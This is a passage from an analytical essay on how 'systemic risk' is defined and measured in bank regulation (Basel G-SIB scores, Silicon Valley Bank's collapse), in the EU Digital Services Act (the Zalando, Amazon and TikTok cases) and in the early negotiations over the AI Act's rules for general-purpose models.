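| | Underwriting | 276 | 9,105 | 303 |
| | Trading volume | 4,129 | 493,546 | 84 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives | 43,913 | 715,872 | 613 |
| | Assets without a market price | 24.3 | 756 | 321 |
| | Securities held for trading or sale | 46.2 | 4,445 | 104 |

The cross-border score is the average of 285 and 219, which is 252. Interconnectedness comes to 114 and complexity to 346. For substitutability, assets held for clients and payments count for a third each, and underwriting and trading volume for a sixth each, which gives 259. The final step is

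(118 + 252 + 114 + 259 + 346) ÷ 5 = 218.

This puts Deutsche Bank in bucket 1, which requires 1 percent of extra capital. This matches the official result that year, when the bank moved down from bucket 2, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*. It was still in bucket 1 in 2026, according to the Chinese-language report *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) by Yicai (第一财经).

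On size alone, Deutsche Bank would have had 118 points and missed the list. It qualifies mainly because it handles over 4 percent of the sampled banks' payments and holds over 6 percent of their privately traded derivatives. The Basel method measures a bank's scale as the share of the world's financial business that would stop or go wrong if the bank failed, and balance sheet size makes up only a fifth of the score.

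Because every indicator is a share, the score works only as a comparison between banks. If all the sampled banks doubled their derivatives and their debts to one another, nobody's score would change. Yet in Acemoglu and colleagues' model the larger debts would make the system more fragile. A supervisor who wanted to know whether the whole system had become more dangerous would need another instrument. (The AI Act's training threshold for models, by contrast, is an absolute amount of computation.)

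### Slow consequences and some gaming

The 29 banks on the 2026 list are the same as in 2025. BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3 and the Japanese group MUFG moved down to bucket 1. JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, and might well be in bucket 5 without the 500-point cap on the substitutability category. The Committee introduced the cap because the category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and the safekeeping of assets more than it had intended. Risk.net reported in *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score* that the cap had kept JPMorgan below the top bucket for twelve years running. The cap limits how much a bank's score can reflect services that customers would struggle to get from another provider, though it can be defended as a correction to a crude formula.

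When a bank moves to a higher bucket, its higher capital requirement takes effect after a long delay. FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) states that the requirement applies from the January fourteen months after publication, so BNP Paribas has until January 2028, two years after the date of the balance sheets used for its new score. The delay is reasonable because banks build up capital gradually from their profits, but it also means that nobody could rely on the list for prompt warning of trouble at a bank.

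The Basel Committee publishes the world totals so that banks can work out how their own decisions would change their scores. In 2009, staff at the IMF, BIS and FSB feared that firms would game criteria this specific, and some banks do shrink their balance sheets around the reporting date. In May 2026 the Committee was still working to address this practice, known as "window dressing".

### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

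Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a California bank that served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). At the end of 2022, the bank had about $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits.

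SVB does not appear in any of the Basel Committee's published samples. If its assets are used as an estimate of total exposures, its size score at the end of 2022 would have been about 19 points. Its overall score would probably have been lower, since SVB had little foreign business and few derivatives compared with the banks on the list. It would have needed to be about seven times larger in every category to reach the cut-off.

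SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Those losses nearly equalled its capital of about $16 billion, but accounting rules did not require SVB to deduct them.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise new capital. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. Managers expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85 percent of deposits. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

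American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually leaves larger depositors with losses. A "systemic risk exception" allows it to do more if the cheapest method would seriously harm economic conditions or financial stability. Two-thirds of the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President. On Sunday 12 March, Janet Yellen approved it for SVB and for Signature Bank of New York, which had failed that day. All of SVB's depositors had access to their money on Monday, but its shareholders were not protected.

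Officials had treated the failure of a bank with perhaps 19 points as systemic. Defenders of the score can fairly reply that it is meant for global banks, and that SVB's failure was unlikely to bring down banks in Tokyo. They can also point out that the officials had only one weekend to act, and that nobody knows what would have happened if large depositors had lost money. But Barr's conclusion went beyond the choice of threshold and applied to roughly the three criteria of 2009. He wrote that a firm's distress can have systemic consequences even if the firm is not extremely large, not highly connected to other financial firms and not a provider of critical services.

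SVB mattered because other banks resembled it. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated that American banks' assets were worth about $2.2 trillion less than their book value. The banks shared an exposure to interest rates, and SVB's failure drew depositors' attention to it. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used data on payments between banks to identify 22 that suffered runs the month SVB failed. The 2009 guidance had allowed for clusters of similar firms and for sudden losses of confidence, but a score that assesses each bank separately captures neither.

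Credit Suisse, which also failed that March, was on the list. Its score measured how much damage its failure could do, not how likely it was to fail. The Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over, and UBS is now in bucket 2, one higher than before the takeover.

### Why the money left so fast

A small example shows why depositors run. A bank owes its depositors 100. It has 20 in cash, plus bonds that will eventually repay 85 but would sell for only 65 today. If everybody waits, the bank will have 105 and can pay them all. If everybody wants their money now, it has only 85, and the last in the queue get nothing. A depositor who merely expects others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) formalised this with a model in which a run can ruin a bank that would otherwise have paid everyone.

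Insured depositors have no need to rush to withdraw their money, but about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, and the ten largest accounts together held $13.3 billion. Many customers had the same investors, who could advise dozens of companies to move their money on the same afternoon. Depositors also had real losses to worry about, so the run was not purely the kind of panic the theory describes.

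Barr attributed the run's speed to social media, a concentrated and closely networked group of depositors, and technology that let them withdraw immediately. His review compared the run with two from 2008, in which Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion in deposits over 16 days and Wachovia lost about $10 billion over eight.

Technology's contribution is less clear. Rose (2023), in *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*, pointed out that large depositors could already move money electronically in 1984, when Continental Illinois lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days. Cipriani and colleagues found that large depositors drove the runs of March 2023 more than small savers with banking apps did. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) found that share prices fell more at banks with more exposure on Twitter. That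 fits Barr's account, but people may also talk more about banks they already have reason to distrust. The evidence seems to point first to who the depositors were and how little insurance they had, with technology removing any remaining delay. These factors have little to do with a bank's share of world payments.

Regulators address the speed of withdrawals separately from the score, through the liquidity coverage ratio. This rule requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. For uninsured deposits from ordinary companies, the international standard assumes that at most 40 percent will leave in that month. SVB, which was exempt from the rule, lost about 25 percent of its deposits in one day and faced withdrawals totaling 85 percent over two days.

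Since then regulators have focused mainly on shorter time horizons and better preparation. In July 2023 American regulators urged banks to arrange emergency borrowing in advance and test that it worked. In January 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, proposed that larger banks hold enough liquidity for five days of severe withdrawals. In May 2026 the Basel Committee was considering whether to revise its September 2008 principles on liquidity risk. Regulators now see velocity as a reason for banks to keep more cash ready, but they have not made it part of the definition of a systemically important bank.

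### What authorities can stop and what they can undo

Finance has several tools for emergencies, and most of them stop a crisis without reversing it.

As lender of last resort, a central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash but has good assets to pledge. This is particularly suited to sudden runs, because the central bank can create money as fast as depositors ask for it. But SVB had pledged too little to the Federal Reserve beforehand, had not tested its borrowing arrangement that year, and could not transfer more securities in time. On 12 March the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans for up to a year and accepted their bonds as collateral at face value, although many were worth less. This removed the pressure to sell the bonds, but the losses remained, and the banks had to cover them from earnings or wait for the bonds to regain their value.

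Guarantees remove depositors' reason to run. If depositors believe a guarantee, it may cost nothing because it is never called on. Once a bank has failed, however, someone has to pay. The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors of SVB and Signature cost about $16 billion, which it charged to larger banks. Guarantees also give depositors less reason to choose a careful bank, and that effect outlasts the crisis.

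Resolution is the orderly handling of a bank that nobody can save. The authorities keep payments and deposits running while investors bear the losses. According to the FSB, banks on the global list must hold debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares, and must plan for their own failure with supervisors from several countries. Swiss officials had such a plan for Credit Suisse but preferred a merger. Both approaches aim to keep customers' services going rather than to restore the bank as it was.

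Trading halts give people time to respond when prices fall sharply. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 percent, pause again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. Halts can also speed up a fall if investors hurry to sell before the pause. China introduced a similar mechanism on 4 January 2016 and abandoned it after four days, having ended trading early on two of them because prices fell so fast. The nearest equivalent for bank deposits is often the weekend, and SVB failed on a Friday, which left a weekend to respond.

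Cancelling transactions comes closest to a true reversal. On 6 May 2010 American share indices, already down, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reports that more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of moments before. The exchanges cancelled them. This flash crash was faster than the run on SVB and did much less lasting damage, so a rapid event need not be irreversible. But cancellation is rare, and the EU's Settlement Finality Directive makes payments final.

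### Output that does not come back

Whether a banking crisis is reversible also depends on what one measures. Deposits and share prices recover, often within a few years. But the country does not regain the production and wages it lost in the meantime, and production may never return to its pre-crisis trend.

Cerra and Saxena (2008) tested this in *Growth Dynamics*, with data from 190 countries. They compared the usual path of output after a crisis with the path it would otherwise have taken. A banking crisis lowered output by about 7.5 percent, and ten years later countries had regained less than one percentage point of that. Growth resumed from a lower level, so a country can be out of recession and still permanently poorer than it would have been without the crisis.

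Teulings and Zubanov (2014), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, objected that such estimates depend heavily on the assumed pattern of growth. Their own method, which needs fewer assumptions, still gave a loss of around 10 percent after eight years. A harder problem is that crises tend to follow booms. If output was unsustainably high before the crisis, part of the measured loss is only the end of the boom, and no statistical method can fully separate that part from the loss the crisis caused.

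Losses also vary widely around the average. Romer and Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, graded the severity of financial distress in 24 countries and found that output losses were persistent but on average moderate. The following year, in *Why Some Times Are Different*, they divided the same countries by how much room their governments had to respond. Where interest rates could still fall and public debt was low, output declined by less than 1 percent after a crisis. Where neither was true, it declined by almost 10 percent. Governments with room to act may also be better run in other ways, so policy probably does not explain the whole difference. Even so, it is hard to call irreversibility a fixed property of a banking crisis if it varies this much with the state of public finances beforehand.

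### Velocity and irreversibility in the official tests

None of the official definitions and scores discussed here uses velocity or irreversibility as a criterion. The 2009 IMF, BIS and FSB definition includes financial services that are only "temporarily unavailable" and allows the damage to the wider economy to appear over an extended period, so a slow and reversible disruption can qualify if it is serious enough. The staff mention speed among the contributing factors, noting that investors who have borrowed heavily sell sooner when prices fall.

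The other official tests also concentrate on scale and connections. The US rules for nonbank financial firms, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), refer to the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness and mix of a firm's activities. *Consultative Document (2nd)*, by the FSB and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, names size, complexity and interconnectedness. Size counts for 20 percent of a bank's score but only 5 percent of an insurer's, according to the comparison in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Identifying Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2014). The systemic risk exception that Yellen invoked depends on how serious the effects would be, and doesn't mention how fast they would arrive or how long they would last.

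The Federal Reserve calculates a second score for America's global banks, which includes the nearest thing to a measure of velocity. It replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, meaning large sums that lenders could soon demand back, and gives more weight to money that falls due earlier. But a bank receives this score only after the ordinary Basel method has identified it as globally important, so SVB never came close to receiving one.

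Irreversibility plays a smaller part. The Basel Committee includes complexity partly because complex banks take more time and money to resolve, and cross-border activity partly because supervisors in several countries have to coordinate. Both reasons concern how hard it is to clean up after a failure. The 2009 guidance had also told authorities to consider whether they could handle a failing firm effectively. The Committee excluded that from the score, so supervisors may not adjust a bank's score for the quality of a country's arrangements for resolving banks.

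## The Digital Services Act's duty to assess systemic risks

Velocity and irreversibility play almost no part in the official tests for banks. A likelier source for them is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on social networks, online marketplaces, search engines and other online services. It introduced the term "systemic risk" into EU digital law two years before the AI Act, and it refers to both rapid spread and irreversible harm. Articles 33 to 35 determine which services must assess systemic risks, what they must examine and what they must do about the risks they find.

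### A tenth of the EU's population

Article 33 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). The Commission designates a platform of this size as a very large online platform, and the extra duties begin four months later. They end if the platform stays below the threshold for a full year.

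Recital 76 bases the threshold on the reasoning that a platform's systemic risks may have a disproportionate impact once it reaches "a significant share of the Union population", which lawmakers set at 10 percent. (Recitals precede the articles of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but create no duties.) If the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10 percent of the new population, rounded to the nearest million. The EU had about 447 million inhabitants in 2020, so at 470 million the threshold would rise to 47 million.

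For this purpose, a user is anyone who sees information on the platform at least once in the period, even if they do not register, click or buy anything. Under Recital 78, the authorities may ask for more frequent figures when a platform's audience grows very fast.

This test is much simpler than the Basel Committee's score for banks. In its 2020 impact assessment, the Commission considered "qualitative" criteria closer to that score, such as a platform's social and economic effects. It rejected them because case-by-case decisions would be slower, costlier and less certain, as the General Court (2025) recounted in its judgment on Amazon.

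### Zalando and Amazon in court

The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods and also lets other sellers use its site. Only the second activity makes it a platform under the DSA. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people a month. Zalando estimated around 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, sided with the Commission in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission could assume that all of them had. Zalando's own figure was below the threshold, so the outcome depended on how visitors were counted. Courthouse News reported that the company would appeal and still denied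 that its "highly curated" shop posed a systemic risk. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, notes, however, that the judges saw no need for a qualitative assessment of whether a service actually causes such risks.

Amazon accepted that its store had more than 45 million users but argued that Article 33 violated several rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. In November 2025 the General Court agreed that the duties interfered with that freedom, since they could be expensive and technically difficult. It still upheld them because lawmakers have broad discretion in complex political and economic matters, and it would have overturned their choice only if it had been "manifestly inappropriate".

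Amazon also argued that large marketplaces guard their reputations, so illegal products are mostly a problem on small ones. The court replied that a platform with a good record could still expose many people to illegal content later, as long as it keeps its audience. Amazon then claimed that dangerous products would not spread faster on a platform with more users. The court found no evidence for this and added that a larger audience means more people can obtain the products, which is a point about scale rather than speed.

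So reach alone is enough for designation. Designation requires a platform to look for systemic risks without establishing what those risks are, much as the training threshold does for AI models. A platform used by every person in Romania would have about 19 million users, too few to qualify, however much it mattered to Romanian politics. Amazon raised this kind of case, and the court answered that platforms confined to one country are less likely to create risks at EU level. Amazon told reporters that it intended to appeal, according to European Newsroom's *Amazon is subject to stricter EU digital rules, court confirms*.

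### Four categories and no definition

Article 34 requires a designated platform to "identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do so at least once a year, and also before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment has to cover four categories:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child;
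- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The DSA lists these risks without defining "systemic risk", so a platform knows which subjects to cover but has no test for when a harm becomes systemic. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF), a research centre in Florence, points out that the AI Act does define the term. The DSA's last three categories refer to "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", which sets no lower limit. Read literally, this wording could cover a single misleading post about a local referendum.

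It is also unclear whether the list is complete. Article 34 requires that the assessment "include" the four categories, which suggests there may be others. Palumbo thinks the Amazon judgment suggests the list is complete, because the judges referred only to risks on it. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies that those were simply the risks relevant to the case. Stanescu's reading seems safer, since nobody had asked the court to decide whether the list was complete.

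For each risk, the platform examines the influence of five things:

1. its recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees) and other algorithms;
2. its content moderation;
3. its terms and conditions and how it enforces them;
4. its systems for choosing and showing advertisements;
5. its handling of data.

It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for instance through fake accounts, and circumstances peculiar to a region, a language or one member state.

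Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It lists eleven examples, such as changing a recommender system, removing illegal content faster, labelling deepfakes and verifying users' ages. The platform chooses among them and must give particular consideration to their effect on fundamental rights. An independent auditor checks the platform's compliance every year.

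### What the text contains on each criterion

| Criterion | Wording in the DSA | Place and legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | At least 45 million users | Article 33, binding for designation |
| | Effects on "a large number of persons" | Recital 79, an example |
| Velocity | "potentially rapid and wide dissemination" | Article 34(2), binding |
| Cascading | No wording about chain reactions | None |
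| Irreversibility | "potential irreversibility", or difficulty in restoring the earlier situation | Recital 79, an example |

Of the three criteria missing from the AI Act's definition, velocity has the strongest basis in the Digital Services Act. Article 34(2) requires the assessment to analyse how amplification and rapid, wide spread affect the risks. Recital 80 explains why, using the example of illegal content that reaches a very large audience through popular accounts. The requirement covers only illegal content and content that breaks the platform's own terms. A true but inflammatory video that breaks neither the law nor those terms falls outside this part of Article 34(2), however fast it spreads, though the platform may still have to consider it under other wording.

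The DSA's "rapid" describes how fast content travels between people, while the AI Code's "high velocity" describes how fast a risk materialises. A false rumour that reaches millions within hours but does its damage over months would be fast under the DSA and perhaps slow under the Code.

Some of the measures platforms can take also involve acting quickly. Recital 87 refers to a 2016 code of conduct under which companies process valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Article 36 allows the Commission to demand special measures in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, if a board of national regulators recommends it.

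Irreversibility appears only in recital 79, in a passage on how to judge the significance of harmful effects. Providers should consider severity and probability, and "could", for example, assess whether the harm would affect many people, whether it might be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to remedy. Article 34, which is binding, mentions severity and probability but none of these examples, so a platform may judge severity in another way. Even so, the recital is much closer to the Code than anything in banking law. The recital and the Code both concern lasting harm to people or society, whether it is impossible or only difficult to undo.

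The Digital Services Act has no comparable wording for cascading, in which one harm causes another. Recital 80 is about amplification, which means that one piece of content reaches more people. Recital 88, in the version that the Council of the European Union (2022) released before publication in the Official Journal, calls for providers to cooperate "where risks are shared across different online platforms". This seems closer to common exposure. If the same disinformation campaign targets five platforms at once, they share a risk even though none of them passed it to the others. Cooperation would also help if a campaign started on one platform and moved to the next, but the recital does not call for anyone to trace that movement.

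### The United Nations test of severity

The examples in recital 79 have a close parallel outside finance and platform law, in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these standards in 2011 to set out how companies should avoid harming people. Under the commentary to Principle 14, companies judge the severity of a harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character".

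The UN human rights office explained these words in a 2012 guide. Scale means how grave the harm is, and scope means how many people it affects, so the AI Code's "scale" corresponds to the UN's "scope". Irremediable character means any limit on restoring those affected to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. Recital 79's examples include the number of people affected and the difficulty of restoring "the situation prevailing prior to the potential impact", but not gravity, which the word "severity" presumably covers.

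The sentence on severity in recital 79 was probably borrowed from the Guiding Principles, given how specific the idea of restoring an earlier situation is. The people who negotiated the DSA knew the Guiding Principles, since recital 47 names them as a standard that companies should respect when they write and enforce their terms and conditions. The sentence on severity was added during those negotiations, as it was not in the Commission's proposal of December 2020. But recital 79 does not mention the Guiding Principles, so there is no open acknowledgment like the one in the Settlement Finality Directive.

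The two tests serve somewhat different purposes. Under the UN guide, one of the three features can be enough to make a harm severe. Suppose a platform reveals the secret address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband, and he kills her. The harm is grave and irremediable, so it is severe even though it affected only one person. To call the risk systemic under the DSA, one would have to show that the platform's design could expose many people in the same way.

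The UN severity test does not include velocity, but under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make irremediable. This connects velocity with irreversibility, which the AI Code lists as separate criteria. A fast-moving harm is especially worrying if it becomes permanent before anyone can respond, and much less so if people can easily undo it later.

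### Whether the Act borrowed from finance

In passages of its 2020 impact assessment quoted by the General Court, the Commission described the largest platforms as "de facto public spaces" with "a systemic role for millions of citizens and businesses". It attributed their greater effect on society to the size of their audience. These passages do not mention banks or contagion, and neither do the final law's articles and recitals on systemic risk.

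Amazon nevertheless based part of its case on a comparison with finance. It argued that banks can pose systemic risks because they belong to an interconnected global system, but that marketplaces cannot, because they do not depend on one another and so form no system through which problems could spread. The General Court rejected this argument in a single paragraph. It held that the DSA is meant to reduce risks "to society as a whole" that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and that a marketplace can pose such risks without any connection to other platforms.

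Palumbo sees the judgment as a break with the habit of interpreting the DSA through financial regulation. He explains that people had turned to finance because it was the only other area of EU law that used the term "systemic risk". On his reading, connections between platforms now matter only if they increase the scale and impact of a risk. Cascading could still count under this approach, as one way a harm reaches many people. The AI Code's drafters cannot have relied on the judgment because it came four months after the Code.

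Finance did influence commentary on the DSA. In July 2023, nine months after the DSA became law, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE, 2023), a Brussels think tank, published a report on how banking's understanding of systemic risk could help with assessments under the DSA. The report recommended thinking of a system as main and peripheral players with direct and indirect links between them, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, CERRE recommends using financial sector as a model for risk assessment*. Because the report applied a financial idea to an existing law, it is not evidence that the drafters had used that idea.

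Stanescu, whose working paper had compared the two fields, accepts that contagion is no longer a necessary part of the concept, but maintains that the DSA still resembles macroprudential regulation in how it supervises companies. Both regimes impose heavier duties on the few firms whose size makes them dangerous, and both require action before harm occurs. In both, courts give the authorities wide latitude because the authorities must make complex and uncertain judgments, which he thinks the Amazon ruling supports.

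The DSA's resemblance to financial regulation is weak evidence that its structure came from there. EU law also requires operators of sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals to assess the danger of major accidents, with stricter rules for larger sites. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data before starting them. Lawmakers could have based the DSA's structure on any of these. Perhaps they took the word "systemic" from banking, since that was the best-known use of the term in EU law. No document discussed here confirms this, and a shared word would not explain where the criteria of velocity and irreversibility came from.

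### Who decides what "civic discourse" means

The DSA lists "civic discourse" among the things at risk, so someone has to decide what good civic discourse is. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, calls the values in the DSA "vaguely-defined and contestable". Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, raises this as a constitutional objection to both the DSA and the AI Act.

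He starts from the principle that the EU's elected lawmakers must make the essential political choices. In *Meroni*, a 1958 case about the scrap metal market, the Court of Justice limited the discretion that European institutions may delegate to other bodies. Later rulings reserved further decisions for the legislature, such as how to balance competing interests and when to allow serious interference with fundamental rights. In one, the court held that lawmakers had to decide which powers border guards could use against people they intercepted at sea.

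Palumbo argues that systemic risk management involves choices of this kind. EU law does not define civic discourse, so platforms have to decide what it means, weigh it against freedom of expression and change their services accordingly, under the Commission's supervision. He fears that decisions will be arbitrary, because there are no objective criteria to check them against, and that the Commission will influence political choices through companies. Citizens would find it hard to challenge the result, because a company took the action, though under pressure from the state.

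The objection does not apply equally to all four categories. Other laws already determine which content is illegal, so a platform has little political discretion when it looks for counterfeit medicines, but it has much more when it assesses effects on "civic discourse". Assessment is also less troubling than mitigation, because studying how a recommender system treats political videos does not yet restrict anyone's speech.

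There is also a good case for open wording. Lawmakers in 2022 could not have listed every feature that platforms would later introduce, and a list of specific harms would soon have been out of date. A detailed legal definition of harmful political speech might also have threatened free expression more than a broad duty to study risks. Platforms were already deciding which political content to promote, mostly without explaining themselves, so a defender of the DSA can argue that it makes them account for their existing power over public debate without giving them more. Palumbo could reply that the Commission, at least, did gain a new power.

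The courts have not settled this dispute. In the Amazon case, a German trade association complained that the duties were vague. The General Court found no proof that this vagueness stopped them from helping to protect consumers. It did not decide who should define the duties more precisely. In Zalando, the court rejected a complaint about legal certainty, but that complaint concerned the rules for designating platforms, which use a numerical threshold.

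### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

Elections are a less disputed case. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* reports a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main systemic risks. In spring 2024, the Commission published guidelines for platforms on protecting elections. Romania held a presidential election that November.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent of the vote. On 4 December the Romanian president released declassified intelligence reports describing some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active about two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them had been created in 2016 and had done little until then. The reports also described payments of about $381,000 from one supporter to TikTok users, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.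 On 6 December Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had begun to vote.

The campaign consisted mainly of short videos, comments and hashtags supporting Georgescu, some of them from paid influencers who did not label them as political advertising. TikTok had around 9 million users in Romania, almost half the population, so the campaign could have reached a very large audience. It is much less clear how many votes it changed, and Georgescu also attracted voters who were angry at the established parties. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping him.

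The campaign also surged within two weeks. A platform that assesses its risks once a year cannot study such a surge in time, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. On 5 December, eleven days after the first round, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about the election, which secured evidence but came too late to affect the first-round vote.

Whether the harm was reversible depends on what one wants to restore. TikTok could remove accounts and videos within hours, and the Constitutional Court could cancel the votes. Romania held a new election in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won, and in that sense the country reversed the result in under six months. But the second election differed from the first because officials had barred Georgescu from standing and voters knew what had happened in between. More than nine million people had cast votes that no longer counted, most of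 them presumably in good faith.

Many Romanians regarded the annulment as the greater harm. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone. Recital 79 refers to how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation, but does not mention the damage the remedy might do. An assessor could reasonably count that damage as part of the difficulty of restoring the earlier situation.

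The case also resembled a cascade. The suspected manipulation led to the annulment, which kept the outgoing president in office beyond his term, and he resigned in February 2025 as parliament moved to suspend him. Article 34 would require TikTok to assess the first step as an effect on elections, but it does not clearly require a platform to foresee the later ones.

On 17 December 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over the election. It is investigating whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risk that coordinated fake activity would exploit its recommender system, and how the company handled political advertising and paid political content. To find an infringement, the Commission must show that TikTok failed in its duties under Articles 34 and 35, and it could find this even if the campaign had little effect on voters. It could then fine TikTok up to 6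 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The DSA sets no deadline for such proceedings, and the Commission had not announced a decision in this one by the end of 2025.

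## How the AI Act attached systemic risk to a model

The AI Act's negotiators attached "systemic risk" to AI models in the last three months of 2023, about a year after the Digital Services Act (DSA) became law. They reused parts of that law and of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on the market power of the largest platforms. Their main papers on AI models do not mention bank contagion.

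### From uses to models

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected high-risk uses, the most strictly regulated of the permitted uses, to make up 5 to 15 percent of AI applications. A model that could serve almost any purpose did not fit this scheme. The Council, representing the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, and still regulated general-purpose AI only where it served a high-risk use. Parliament went much further when it voted six months later. It wanted the developers of every "foundation model", then the usual name for a general-purpose model, to reduce the foreseeable harm their models could do to people's health, safety and rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

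Parliament, the Council and the Commission reconcile such differences in closed meetings called trilogues. At the trilogue on 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission orally suggested two tiers. Foundation models would be subject to good practices such as documentation and testing, and some of them might also face further duties such as outside audits. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relayed this from press reports.

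Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, developed the idea in a note to the member states' ambassadors on 17 October (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It is the earliest negotiating paper discussed here to apply the term "systemic risk" to AI models, although there may be an earlier one. The note says that some models need closer attention because they have very high capabilities, or emergent ones that "are not yet fully understood". The risks it gives as examples are a risk to life or public health at large, and harm to democracy through massive disinformation.

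The note proposed three sets of duties:

- Developers of any foundation model would document and test it, and inform the firms that build on it.
- Developers of "very capable" foundation models would also submit to outside testing and audits, and would assess and reduce risks, including systemic ones.
- Providers of general-purpose systems "used at scale", meaning widely used products built on such models, would also arrange outside testing and assess systemic risks.

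The presidency thus had separate concerns about what a model can do and how many people use the products built on it. It proposed to presume high capability from the amount of computation used in training, but did not yet name a threshold. For wide use, it suggested thresholds of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, both in square brackets because nobody had agreed on them.

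### The objections of France, Germany and Italy

Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that an agreement on tiers seemed within reach after the trilogue of 24 October. By mid-November, France and Germany opposed it. They wanted the law to regulate according to the risk posed by AI systems rather than by the underlying models, Mangin reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

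Italy joined them in a paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of "untested norms", as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023). TIME reported that, under the proposal, developers would have to publish certain information, such as how they had tested a model for safety, but would face no penalties at first.

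The three governments could fairly say that the rest of the Act regulated uses, and that the same model may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. But a small firm often cannot repair a flaw in a model it has bought. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued on these grounds for putting duties on the developers, who are often among the industry's most powerful companies. France and Germany were probably also thinking of their own developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

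On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. It also introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted. Negotiators still parted on 27 November without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

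### Ten days from draft to deal

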